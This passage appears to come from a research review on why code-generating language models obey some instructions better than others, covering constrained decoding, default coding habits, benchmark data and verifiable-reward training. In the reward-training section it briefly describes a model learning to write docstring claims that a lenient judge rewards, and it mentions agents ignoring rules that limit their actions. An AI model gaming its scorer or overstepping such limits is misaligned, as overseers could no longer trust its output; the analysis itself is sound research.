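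These theorems concern exact answers in the worst case, so they don't predict that models will fail on everyday code. The orders function is a few lines long, and a programmer can see whether it changes the orders. The theorems also don't separate surface constraints from semantic ones, since exact length is a surface constraint.

### Enforcing a rule from outside

The software around the model can check some constraints. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes grammar-constrained decoding, in which a parser follows the text and masks every token that would provably lead outside the grammar, so the model cannot choose it. *GrammarRL* (2026) notes that this works for any constraint whose permitted next tokens can be worked out from the text so far. That includes camelCase and docstrings, but not the repeated-call rule, which no single token breaks. A mask for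 non-mutation would miss changes in helper functions, just as a syntax-tree query does. Blocking the `=` after `order["status"]` would also leave a half-written statement that has no other use.

Getting stuck like this is a general problem with masking. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and that every continuation of one is valid but only 1% of the continuations of the other are. Masking leaves both at 50%, because both can still lead to valid text. The formula would give them about 99% and 1%. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) traces the error to masks that check only whether the text so far is grammatical. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that a standard fast version of the method produces grammatical text with the wrong probabilities. Grammar-aligned decoding, which *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) credits to Park and colleagues,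 approaches the right probabilities in the limit. But even a perfect correction enforces only the grammar, so it wouldn't rule out grammatical code that charges a customer twice.

### Thirty-six rules that a program can check

If compliance depended only on whether a program can check the rule, models should follow all checkable rules about equally well. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) has data that can test this, although for short essays instead of code. Vasileva wrote verifiers for 36 rules in eight families and gave 15 models between one and twelve rules at a time. The results cover 314,108 checks on prompts whose rules were compatible. The table averages her figures for the individual rules in seven of the families.

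| Family | Example | Pass rate alone | Pass rate over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Include exactly N bullet points | 96% | 64% |
| Lexical | Avoid a given word | 86% | 64% |
| Numerical | Use no digits | 72% | 54% |
| Relational | Rank items from pairwise comparisons | 82% | 50% |
| Word-level | Never repeat a word | 64% | 40% |
| Ordering | Make each sentence longer than the last | 74% | 35% |
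| Self-referential | State the text's own word count | 28% | 18% |

Structural rules, the remaining family, vary too much for an average to be useful. When given only one rule, models always produced the required number of sentences or paragraphs, but they produced a palindromic pattern of sentence lengths only 42% of the time. Across all prompts, the pass rate was 54% for sentence counts and at most 15% for exact word and character counts. As Vasileva added rules to a prompt, pass rates for structural rules fell from their initial levels twice as fast as those for lexical rules.

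The number of rules matters a great deal as well. This table gives the share of individual rules that models met:

| Model | 1 rule | 4 rules | 8 rules | 12 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 70.7% | 55.7% | 40.7% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% |

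On average, each added rule cuts the pass rate to about 92% of its previous value. The share of essays that meet every rule falls much faster, to 5.7% with eight rules and 1.4% with twelve. As in *CIFE*, most of this drop comes from the all-or-nothing scoring, since failures on different rules were nearly independent, though Vasileva calls it a phase transition.

Some of the decline comes from the set-up. Most models had 4,096 tokens for their output, including reasoning. With a larger budget, DeepSeek V4 Pro began failing most essays at five rules instead of three. About half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on satisfiable prompts were refusals. The verifiers also made mistakes. In a sample of near misses on the ranking puzzle, about 27% of the reported failures were correct answers that the program couldn't parse.

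None of this explains why the families differ so much. Vasileva argues that they differ because some rules need sustained tracking while others need a single decision. As evidence, she shows that pass rates fall fastest for rules on which models earn a lot of partial credit without passing. This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because her measure of partial credit depends on how each verifier awards it, and she computes the measure from the same pass rates whose decline it is meant to predict.

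Sorting individual rules by span is a more direct test of token-local checkability:

| Rule | Text needed to recognise a violation | Alone | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | The word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | The digit | 99% | 83% |
| Avoid a given letter | One word | 47% | 51% |
| Write at least N words per sentence | One sentence | 98% | 53% |
| Make sentences steadily longer or shorter | Two sentences | 52% | 29% |
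| Never repeat a word | All the text so far | 47% | 28% |
| Make the total word count divisible by N | The whole text | 24% | 22% |
| Include a list of given words | The whole text | 98% | 80% |

Most of the table fits the explanation. Pass rates are highest for rules that a single word can break, and they tend to fall as the span grows. The last row is an exception, since models complied 80% of the time even though a missing word is certain only when the essay ends. A model can satisfy this rule at any point and can't break it afterwards, whereas a rule against repeating words needs attention at every word until the end. So how much continuous tracking a rule requires seems to matter separately from its span. In code, the repeated-call rule may be easier than its span suggests, because deciding early to record charged orders takes care of most of what the rule requires.

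### Why a banned letter is hard

The banned letter is the other exception. Models fail this rule about half the time, even though a single word can break it. A program can check the rule by searching for one character, but a language model receives text as numbered tokens, not characters. It may read `Total` as a single token, whose number doesn't show that the word contains an "a". The model must have learned each token's spelling from its training text.

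Vasileva's data suggest that models fail to recognise violations rather than lose track of the rule. With eight or more rules in the prompt, models kept 95% of the pass rate they had with the letter rule alone. The 5,267 failures included 4,022 real slips in the essay, 989 refusals whose wording contained the letter, and 210 cases in which the model broke the rule by restating it. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, cite experiments in which character-by-character input combined with step-by-step reasoning raised letter-counting accuracy from under 10% to between 90% and 98%. Because those experiments changed both at once, they don't show how much of the gain came from the input.

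Whether a violation is local therefore depends on how the text is split into tokens. Tokenization hardly affects the camelCase rule, because `_total` and `Total` are different tokens. A limit on characters per line is harder to follow because the model has to add up the lengths of tokens whose spelling it learns only indirectly. Yan and colleagues found that models repeatedly violated such limits.

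### What happens when a length rule becomes local

Xie and Lee changed the span of a rule without changing the rule. They asked models for texts of exactly N words, with N between 1 and 1,000. One version of the prompt only stated the number, while the other also required the model to print a countdown marker before each word, as in `<3>charge <2>each <1>order <0>`. They removed the markers before counting the words. With the countdown, the model doesn't have to track how much it has written, because the previous marker determines the next one.

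The share of texts with exactly the right length rose from 1.9% to 94.2% for GPT-4.1, from 0.7% to 86.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.6% to 72.1% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. But GPT-4.1-nano stayed at 46.0%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini rose only from 41.6% to 51.2%. Its average error also grew because it sometimes refused or stopped early.

This is the best evidence that span matters, though it has a confound. The markers also remind the model of the length rule before every word, so we would also expect an improvement if the problem were fading attention. Comparing numbered markers with unnumbered ones would separate these effects, because unnumbered markers provide the reminder without the count.

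Without help, models can still track length roughly. *LIFEBench* (2025) asked models to insert a marker every 100 words. Most kept close to that interval in shorter texts, but accuracy fell as the texts grew, and Qwen2.5-7B's markers were anywhere from 50 to 800 words apart. Exact line counts, which could also be required of code, seem to be hard as well. Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts that no essay could fully satisfy, to see which rules models would give up. Models kept to the line count in 6.7% of checks on these prompts, compared with 92.7% for avoiding a given word.

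### Does revising help most where the span is wide?

If a wide span makes a constraint hard, drafting and then revising should improve compliance with wide-span constraints most, because the second pass can read the finished code. A model reviewing the orders function can read `order["status"] = "paid"` and detect that nothing records past charges.

The existing evidence gives this prediction little support. When Vasileva had models check and correct their essays, the share that met every rule rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, by 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and not at all for Claude 4.7 Opus. We can't tell from those totals whether compliance improved most on the wide-span rules. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) improved control of exact length by having models count words as they drafted and reformat the text afterwards, but the gain may have come from the counting. Xie and Lee report that their countdown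 beat a draft-then-revise method, so a running count helped more than revising a full draft.

The follow-up setting of *CODEALIGNBENCH* even showed the opposite pattern in Python, improving compliance with cosmetic instructions more than with semantic ones, though the judge may have inflated the cosmetic gain.

A more serious difficulty is that models often break rules with a very short span, where the violation is visible as soon as the model writes it. Examples include the PascalCase rule in *CodeIF* and the docstring rules in SWE-CC.

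A model can recognise a violation and still be inclined to commit it. *Harness-IF* labels these properties separately, giving each of its 642 constraints one tag for whether it agrees with the model's default and others for observability and verifiability. The formula shows why the inclination matters even for a local rule. Suppose the model treats `_total` as having a 5% chance of satisfying the camelCase rule, when the true chance is zero. Multiplying this by the token's default probability gives 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.046, against 0.08 for the two compliant tokens together, so the model still writes the underscore 37% of the time. If it makes the same error on the docstring rule but would have written a docstring 90% of the time anyway, it omits the docstring in only about 0.6% of cases. The model recognises both violations equally well, so the sixtyfold difference comes entirely from what it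 would have written without the instruction.

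## How much do default coding habits pull against an instruction?

In that example, the docstring and camelCase rules differed sixtyfold only because the model followed them at different rates when uninstructed. If real models work this way, their default coding habits should predict which constraints they break. Semantic constraints would then fail more often than surface ones only if they oppose those habits more often.

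### Where default idioms come from

Pretraining makes a model likely to follow each language's common coding conventions. After `order`, it favours `_total` in a Python file but `Total` in a Java file, because Java programmers write names like `orderTotal`.

Public code is also consistent with the idea that models reinforce each language's own naming convention. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) compared GitHub repositories whose commit messages reveal the use of language models with repositories whose messages don't. The first group used more snake_case (the underscore style) in Python, 80.2% against 73.2%, and more camelCase in Java, 85.6% against 77.8%. The two groups may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that models caused the difference.

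Models also have defaults for larger choices, such as which library to use. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from the generation of GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 on 525 Python tasks, without naming a library. The models used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. They used the data library pandas in 58% of tasks and its newer competitor Polars in none. The prompt told the models to use some external library, but their preferences were similar when the prompt was worded differently.

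Twist and colleagues found that models chose Python for 90 to 97% of tasks that left the programming language open. They also gave models five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a low-latency trading platform. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust. When asked which language suited each project, models ranked their most-used language first in only 7 of the 40 combinations. So a model can give sensible advice about which language to use and still write in another out of habit.

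Frequency in public code doesn't fully explain these defaults. Python's share of GitHub is well below 90%, so Twist and colleagues suspect that model developers favour Python when selecting training data, or encourage it in later training.

A default also depends on the surrounding code. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) measured how often models completed code with deprecated calls, which a library's maintainers have marked as outdated. The rate was 70–90% when the surrounding function was outdated and 9–18% when it was up to date. For the same model, a rule against deprecated calls therefore works against a strong default in an old codebase but is almost redundant in a new one.

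### What an instruction has to overcome

A simple model of the contest between habit and instruction uses log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Suppose an instruction adds a fixed amount, its push:

log-odds of compliance = log-odds of the compliant form without the instruction + push

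An instruction that adds 4 to the log-odds of compliance multiplies the odds by about 55. If the model writes docstrings 90% of the time unasked, the odds are 9 to 1 and the log-odds are 2.2. Adding 4 gives 6.2, which is a compliance rate of 99.8%. If it writes camelCase 1% of the time unasked, the log-odds are −4.6. Adding 4 gives −0.6, or about 36%. The compliance rates differ widely even though the instruction has the same effect on the log-odds in both cases.

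| Uninstructed rate | Push of 2 | Push of 4 | Push of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 29% |
| 1% | 7% | 36% | 80% |
| 10% | 45% | 86% | 98% |
| 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 99.97% |

The table also shows why a benchmark can't separate good instruction-followers from mediocre ones if its rules match what models do by default. In the bottom row, tripling the instruction's push adds less than two points.

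This is Yang and Klein's formula in another form. The push is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's estimated chance of compliance after the compliant token and its estimate after the violating token. In the earlier camelCase example, these estimates were 1 and 0.05, so the push was about 3. Token-local checkability should therefore increase the push, while the default idiom sets the starting point. Both explanations can be true, and a local rule can still fail if its starting point is low enough.

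Treating the push from a default habit as fixed is a simplification, because earlier choices affect later ones. A model is more likely to write a camelCase name in a file that already contains ten of them, much as it is more likely to make outdated calls when the surrounding code is outdated.

### Tang's study of opposed constraints

Tang tested whether developers could shorten their constraints without losing compliance. The study had twelve tasks, four each in web interfaces, backend services and Python tools, with six constraints per task. Two of the six were opposed constraints, which Tang chose in advance. For example, one web task required a component to use CSS Modules, which keep styles in a separate file that the code imports, whereas a model would tend to write the styles inline. A Python task required the tool to parse with only regular expressions instead of Python's built-in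 parser.

Seven combinations of models worked through each task in three stages: design, implementation and review. This produced 247 complete pipelines and 1,482 pattern-matching checks. Average compliance was 0.998 for ordinary constraints and 0.905 for those opposed by default coding habits, a gap of 9.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 11.8). In Tang's breakdown, 46 of the 494 checks on opposed constraints failed, compared with one of the 988 on ordinary constraints.

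The wording of the constraints made no detectable difference to compliance. Tang wrote each set as terse tags (122 characters on average), compact phrases (154) and full sentences (428). Overall compliance was 97.2%, 96.3% and 97.0%, respectively. The confidence interval for the difference between tags and full sentences runs from −2.6 to +2.1 points, which is consistent with a small effect but not a large one. In the log-odds model, stating a rule at greater length doesn't seem to raise the log-odds of compliance.

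Two rules account for 36 of the 46 failures. Models broke the CSS Modules rule in 17 of 21 runs of one task (81%) and a ban on inline styles in 19 of 21 runs of another (90%). They broke the other opposed constraints in about 2% of checks, so they usually overrode their defaults.

A program can check both styling rules with a pattern match, looking for an import of a file ending in `.module.css` or for the characters `style={{`, which open an inline style. An inline style also becomes visible within a few tokens. These surface constraints are among the easiest to check, yet the models broke them in more than four out of five runs, so difficulty in detecting violations doesn't explain the failures.

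### The follow-up, and how far to trust the results

Since all 36 of those failures concerned styling, Tang ran a follow-up with eight other opposed constraints. Claude Opus did four tasks nine times each under rules such as no `logging` module, no `async` functions and no f-strings, which are Python's usual way of inserting values into text. Seven of the eight constraints never failed, according to the results table. The study's text gives six because it leaves out a rule about data storage.

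The model broke the eighth constraint, a ban on the `urllib` library, all nine times. It avoided the library when fetching web pages, using a raw network connection instead, but used `urllib.parse` to split the web address into its parts. Tang interprets this as a default habit persisting in a minor part of the task. Tang also suggests that a ban on a whole library may be easier to misread than a ban on one function. The model may have thought the rule covered only network requests.

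The f-string result doesn't fit easily with a simple version of the explanation. Suppose Opus avoids f-strings unasked only 1% of the time, which is a plausible guess. Nine successes out of nine are consistent with a true compliance rate as low as 72%, but even that rate would require the instruction to raise the log-odds of compliance by about 5.5. With the same increase, the inline-style rule would fail 90% of the time only if models avoided inline styles unasked in about one run in 2,000. It seems more likely that the increase varies a great deal between rules, or between models, since the follow-up used only one model.

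There are other reasons for caution. Tang worked alone and ran everything on one platform, Tencent's WorkBuddy. The task with the CSS Modules rule also required a single output file, although CSS Modules need a second one. Tang attributes five failures to this conflict and 17 to the model's default, which would make 22 failures in 21 runs. Every run included both rules, so there is no way to tell how many failures came from habit. The other styling task also called for a CSS Modules import, and would have had the same problem if it also required a single file.

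The scorer was another weak point. It first reported 73 failures, and Tang's corrections reduced this to 47. The main audit covered every remaining failure but only 30 passes, so it was far better at removing false failures than at finding missed ones. The study describes this audit in one place as the author's review and in another as the work of four language models.

Tang never ran the tasks without the constraints, which is the most serious gap in the evidence on defaults. Fixing the labels in advance was good practice, but they only sort constraints into two groups. According to Tang, the `urllib` ban failed and the `logging` ban worked because `urllib` is more deeply embedded in the model's usual approach to the task. The evidence for that is mostly the failures themselves.

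### Measuring the habit separately

A fair test has to measure the habit first, then check whether it predicts failure. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) did this for one-word answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Each of 2,500 prompts had an obvious answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana computed the probability of that word without the constraint, then added an instruction not to use it and sampled 16 answers per prompt.

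The last column of the table gives the push that each violation rate implies, if we place every prompt in the middle of its range.

| Probability of the word without the ban | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban | Implied push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 1,004 | 5% | 0.7 |
| 20–40% | 165 | 14% | 1.0 |
| 40–60% | 146 | 21% | 1.3 |
| 60–80% | 282 | 22% | 2.1 |
| 80% or more | 903 | 44% | 2.4 |

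The model broke a rule more often when its habit against that rule was stronger. This is the best support for the explanation, because the habit was measured without using any data about the failures. All the rules were equally easy to check, had the same form and were a similar distance from the answer.

But violations rise less steeply than a fixed push would predict. A push of 1.3 throughout would take them from 3% in the lowest range to 71% in the highest. The instruction seems to have a stronger effect against strong habits. Individual prompts varied widely around these averages. In the top range, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in prompts where the model's most likely answer complied, but by only 0.19 where it didn't. Part of that difference follows from how Rana defines failure. Still, the instruction tended to work either almost completely or hardly at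 all, and the strength of the habit doesn't explain which of the two happened.

Attention didn't distinguish failures from successes either, at least by Rana's measure. In the top range, the words "Do not" received the same small share of attention in both. The two groups differed in the last six of the model's 28 layers. In those layers, the feed-forward networks, which process each position separately, raised the forbidden word's score more in the failures.

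The instruction made the forbidden word more likely in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Rana suggests that rules should avoid naming what they ban, but hasn't tested this. In code, this would mean writing "put all styles in a CSS Module" instead of "do not use inline styles".

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from longer texts. Models played Taboo in Italian, describing the word on each of 194 cards without using five related words. When the prompt didn't mention the ban, Gemma-3-4b avoided the related words 34.0% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 24.7%. Including the ban raised these rates to 91.2% and 72.2%, pushes of 3.0 and 2.1. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned before answering, it reached 97.4%, a push of between 4.3 and 4.7. Reasoning roughly doubled the push, which may be why some newer models override habits that older ones can't.

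The best comparison on code comes from SWE-CC, where agents that had to find the projects' rules themselves obeyed commit rules and documentation rules about equally often. Supplying the rules in a local file raised compliance with the commit rules by 27 points but barely changed compliance with the documentation rules, which implies pushes of 1.7 and almost zero, respectively. Imperfect checkers may account for some of this difference, but the starting rates can't, since they were nearly the same. So the uninstructed rate matters, but it isn't enough to predict compliance.

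### Habits larger than the banned form

Sometimes a model breaks a rule because of a habit broader than the thing the rule mentions. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked small models to explain topics without a particular punctuation mark. Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the ban on semicolons in 100% of its responses and the ban on commas in 99.2%, but the ban on colons in only 65.8%. It tends to organise explanations under headings such as "Step 1:", which contain colons.

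Commas were not the hardest mark to avoid, even though almost every long explanation uses them, so a mark's frequency alone does not determine how hard a ban is to follow. Adding a comma ban even made the colon ban easier to follow, and compliance rose to 98.3% when the prompt banned both. Apparently the comma ban led the model to give up its usual step-by-step layout, which also removed the colons. Responses under a comma ban were about half as long and noticeably less thorough, a drop in quality that a verifier wouldn't detect.

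The habit differs between models. Qwen-2.5-7B avoided colons 96.7% of the time but semicolons only 83.3%. The habit also seems to come largely from later training. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran the same test on base models, which have only been pretrained, and found no consistent loss of thoroughness, whereas the versions trained to follow instructions all lost some. So pretraining may supply the naming style, while later training adds habits of layout and manner that an instruction must also overcome. The same could be true of docstrings and comments in code.

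*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 tasks that go against such trained conventions. In 198 of them the model must write code without comments, and in 82 it must avoid normal formatting, for example by giving ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs. A program could check most of these rules, yet on the English tasks the 22 models averaged 78% for code without comments and only 45% for unusual formatting. Judge models scored the responses, and some coding tasks have other requirements, so the 78% doesn't measure compliance with the comment rule alone.

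Following ordinary instructions well didn't guarantee a high rank on *Inverse IFEval*. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct ranked fifth among the models on IFEval, a standard test of checkable instructions, but fifteenth on *Inverse IFEval*. The model's reasoning version did much better on unusual formatting in English, scoring 58% against 22%. For code without comments, reasoning raised the score from 71% to 83% on the Chinese tasks but lowered it from 85% to 80% on the English ones. As in Tang's study, nobody measured how often models would have complied unasked, so we can't say whether the formatting habit is stronger or the instruction weaker.

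### Forms a model never writes

A model may rarely write something uninstructed either because it has a competing habit or just because no one has asked for it. It hardly ever writes `orderTotal` in Python because it habitually writes `order_total`, and to follow a camelCase rule it has to override that habit everywhere the name occurs. It also never writes `# owner: payments team` at the top of a file unless someone asks, but no habit competes with that comment, so the model can add it and write the rest of the file as it otherwise would.

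The log-odds model treats these cases alike. Taken literally, it even implies that no instruction can succeed when the uninstructed rate is exactly zero, because the log-odds are then minus infinity. In practice, models often follow such instructions, including requests for a comment they never write unasked. A better starting point is therefore the probability of the strongest alternative, meaning whatever the model would otherwise put in the same place, which is what Rana measured. The owner comment has hardly any such alternative.

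By this definition, only the camelCase rule is an opposed constraint. Opposed constraints might also need different remedies from unopposed ones. Stating the required form clearly is probably enough when no habit competes with it. When one does, it may help to block that habit from outside the model, for example by masking underscores, or to place compliant code nearby so that the local default changes.

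The distinction is harder to apply to semantic constraints. In the orders example, models seldom add a record of past charges unasked, but the record doesn't replace anything in the function, so the repeated-call rule looks more like the owner comment than like camelCase. The ban on mutation does compete with a habit, because the natural way to mark an order as paid is `order["status"] = "paid"`. Models usually follow the ban, but if competing habits are what matters, it could be harder to enforce in functions that need to mark progress. A competing habit may also explain why some agents ignore rules that limit what they do, such as leaving unrelated files alone, though reinforcement learning could equally be responsible.

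### The same rule in Python and Java

The explanation makes two predictions that don't depend on knowing the failures in advance. The first is that compliance should be lower when the opposing habit is stronger, as measured in runs without the instruction. *code_transformed* (2025) shows how to collect such data for names. It had models solve each problem 32 times, extracted the names from the code and sorted them by style. For strongly opposed rules, 32 runs are too few if each run offers only one opportunity. A form with a true rate of 1% would be missing from 72% of such samples, making it look the same as a form with a rate of 0.1%. With a push of 4, though, compliance should reach 36% for the 1% form and only 5% for the 0.1% form. Reading the token probabilities directly, as Rana did, avoids this problem where an open model allows it.

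The other prediction is that the same naming rule should change difficulty between languages. Here are the expected compliance rates with a push of 4, if models follow each language's convention in 90% of names and use the other style in 1%:

| Rule | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Use camelCase for variables | 36% | 99.8% |
| Use snake_case for variables | 99.8% | 36% |

The instruction, the pattern that checks it and the span of a violation are the same in both columns, so differences in how easily a violation can be seen or verified can't produce the reversal. The rates are invented. A capable model with a larger push might score well in all four cells, but it should still score lower in the opposed ones.

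*TokDrift* (2025) converted existing code from camelCase to snake_case in Java and from snake_case to camelCase in Python. It tested whether models cope with unusual names in their input, not whether they obey a rule about names in their output. A compliance test would need prompts that contain no code in either style, since nearby names change the default. It should also score only names of two or more words that the model itself defines. Otherwise, unavoidable calls to Python library functions such as `read_csv` would count as violations of a camelCase rule.

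## Does reinforcement learning favour constraints a program can check?

Default habits determine where a model starts, but they don't explain why some instructions affect it more than others. One possible reason is that models get more practice at following some instructions during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model earns a reward for obeying an instruction only if a program can check that it obeyed. Programs can easily check most surface constraints but far fewer semantic ones, so this training could open a gap between them even if both were equally easy to follow.

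### How the training works

Suppose a developer trains a model on the orders task with the camelCase rule. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has four steps:

1. The model writes several versions of the function, say eight.
2. The verifier gives a version 1 point if all its names obey the rule and 0 otherwise.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. The result is the version's advantage.
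4. The software adjusts the model to make the tokens in versions with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. A limit on each adjustment keeps the model from changing too abruptly.

If two of the eight versions comply, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two compliant versions each get an advantage of +1.73, and the other six each get −0.58. Every token in a version gets the same advantage, so the software also reinforces loops and comments in the compliant versions that have nothing to do with naming. Over many groups, these incidental effects tend to cancel out, while the preference for `orderTotal` remains.

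If all eight versions fail or all eight comply, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the rule. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, sampled 16 responses per prompt. If the model obeys a rule 10% of the time, 81% of groups of that size contain at least one success. At 1% compliance the figure is 15%, and at 0.1% it is 1.6%. Training therefore starts slowly on strongly opposed constraints and on those the model lacks the skill to meet.

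Partial credit helps training because a response that breaks one constraint scores higher than one that breaks them all. *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) trained models on instructions that another copy of the model made progressively harder, and scored each response by the share of constraints it met. A model trained with credit only for responses that met every constraint scored 2.6 points lower on IFEval.

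### What a noisy scorer costs

The scoring errors that distort benchmark results also weaken training. As before, *s* and *f* are the shares of compliant outputs and of violations that a scorer passes. If a pass earns 1 point, obeying the constraint earns *s* on average and breaking it earns *f*. The expected reward for obeying instead of disobeying is therefore *s* − *f*, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The numbers here are illustrative:

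| Scorer | Average reward for obeying | Average reward for disobeying | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern match | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Judge model | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this problem. If half the outputs comply, complying raises an output's advantage by an average of 1.96 with the pattern match and 0.91 with the judge. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the developer would need about 4.6 times as many outputs with the judge to get an equally clear signal.

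A judge can also distort training when every output in a group violates the constraint. With these error rates, it would pass some violations and reject others in 97% of groups of eight, and training would make the passed violations more likely. Random errors cancel out over time, but systematic errors can't be averaged away. For example, if the judge tends to pass any function whose docstring claims it is safe to call twice, the model learns to write that claim.

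Real judges can be about this noisy. The judge in *SEIF* agreed with human annotators in 73–74% of cases, which implies a difference of about 0.47 if half the responses complied. But real programs can be much worse than the pattern match in the table. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, tested scorers on pairs of responses in which one response followed the instruction better:

| What the worse response violated | Programs chose correctly | Judge model chose correctly |
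|---|---|---|
| Length, format or keyword rules | 60.6% | 31.5% |
| Style or content rules | 13.2% | 48.1% |

The judge's 48.1% is below the 50% expected from random guessing, so ties presumably counted as errors. A language model wrote the programs, which may have introduced some of the mistakes. Each scorer did better on the constraints that suit it, but the programs' 60.6% is not far above the judge's score. The difference in reward quality between surface and semantic constraints may therefore be smaller than the illustration suggests.

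### What models have practised

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Earlier methods used a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced it with programs that checked whether mathematical answers were correct and whether responses followed simple instructions. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, this stage of training used only about 10,000 prompts, after instruction tuning on about a million examples.

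That small amount of training added little to Tülu's ability to follow checkable instructions, which came mostly from other training. Pyatkin and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.8% on IFEval after instruction tuning, 81.1% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 82.4% after the reinforcement learning stage.

More training with rewards computed by programs can produce large gains. *MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained six models on 7,906 instructions with constraints on content, format, language and length. Programs counted the constraints each response met, and that count was the reward. On test instructions made in the same way, the share of responses that met every constraint rose from 36% to 88% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 60% to 86% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning. Both gains are larger than the 24-point gap between surface and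 semantic constraints that small models showed in MultiCodeIF.

Ye and colleagues also compared the models' parameters before and after training. The largest relative changes were in the attention modules, spread fairly evenly across the layers. In the examples they examined, the words stating a constraint had more influence on the output after training. If training increases the influence of instructions in general, semantic constraints should benefit too, and the gap might not grow. But the changes in the attention parameters, though large, may not have caused the better compliance. Researchers could test this directly by restoring the old attention parameters in the trained model and checking whether compliance falls.

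None of these instructions concerned code. Ye and colleagues checked that training preserved coding ability, and they expect their method to work for coding constraints, but they didn't test this. The 24 types of hard constraint in *SEIF* include banned words, sentence counts, JSON output and text without commas, and none is specific to code. *SEIF* also used the model itself to judge these constraints, so its results don't show the effect of rewards computed by programs.

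### Does the practice transfer?

Training on prose constraints could still affect code if the skill transfers. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench from 58 checkable constraints that don't appear in the IFEval benchmark, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 scored below 50% on IFBench, although many much smaller models exceeded 80% on IFEval. The researchers conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. However, the researchers deliberately chose challenging constraints for IFBench, so difficulty may explain part of the difference.

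The researchers then trained the Tülu model on IFEval's constraint types and 29 new ones, none of which appears in IFBench. In the results table, its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. These are gains of about 1.0 and 0.9 in log-odds, so the training helped almost as much with unfamiliar constraints as with those it included. The IFBench score stayed low because it started low. Leaving out all constraints on upper and lower case also barely affected the IFEval score, so a model may get better at following camelCase rules without being trained on them.

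IFBench contains only checkable constraints, so it can't show whether the benefit extends to semantic ones. Peng and colleagues came closer to testing this by training models on about 22,000 instructions, using programs to score length, format and keyword constraints and a judge model to score the rest. One Tülu model's score on CFBench, a benchmark with a broad range of constraints, rose from 63% to 72%. The trained model did notably worse when only the programs or only the judge supplied rewards than when both did.

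Rewards from programs alone therefore didn't bring the full benefit, as the explanation predicts. But this evidence comes from prose rather than code, and an overall drop doesn't show which kind of constraint the model followed less well. A model trained with a judge may also learn to produce what judges score highly. CFBench scores also depend heavily on the set-up. The same trained model scored 72% in tests by Peng and colleagues and 41% in a later comparison by Ren and colleagues.

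### Checkable constraints need not be local or rewarded

Most of the constraints in these experiments concern the form of the text, and many of the violations are visible in a few words. To separate the reward explanation from token-local checkability, we need constraints for which the two explanations predict different results.

| | Violation visible in the nearby code | Violation not visible in the nearby code |
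|---|---|---|
| A program can check it | camelCase names | No circular imports; running time under one second |
| No program can reliably check it | Names that a new colleague would understand | Each module keeps to its own responsibilities |

Compliance should differ between the columns if locality matters most, and between the rows if the availability of a verifier matters most. Import rules can fall in either column. A direct import from a forbidden layer is visible on one line, provided the model keeps track of which file it is writing. An indirect import through another module is visible only in the other files, but a program can find it by following the imports.

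However, training may not use a verifier even when one exists. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* that academic benchmarks for coding agents tend to reward completing the task, as measured by unit tests. If training does the same, the most heavily rewarded requirement in coding is semantic, because unit tests check what code does. A model should then follow a semantic constraint that ordinary tests cover, such as returning 0 for an empty matrix, better than a naming rule that training didn't reward. The results in *CIFE* are consistent with this, since rules about input and output were among the easier ones to follow.

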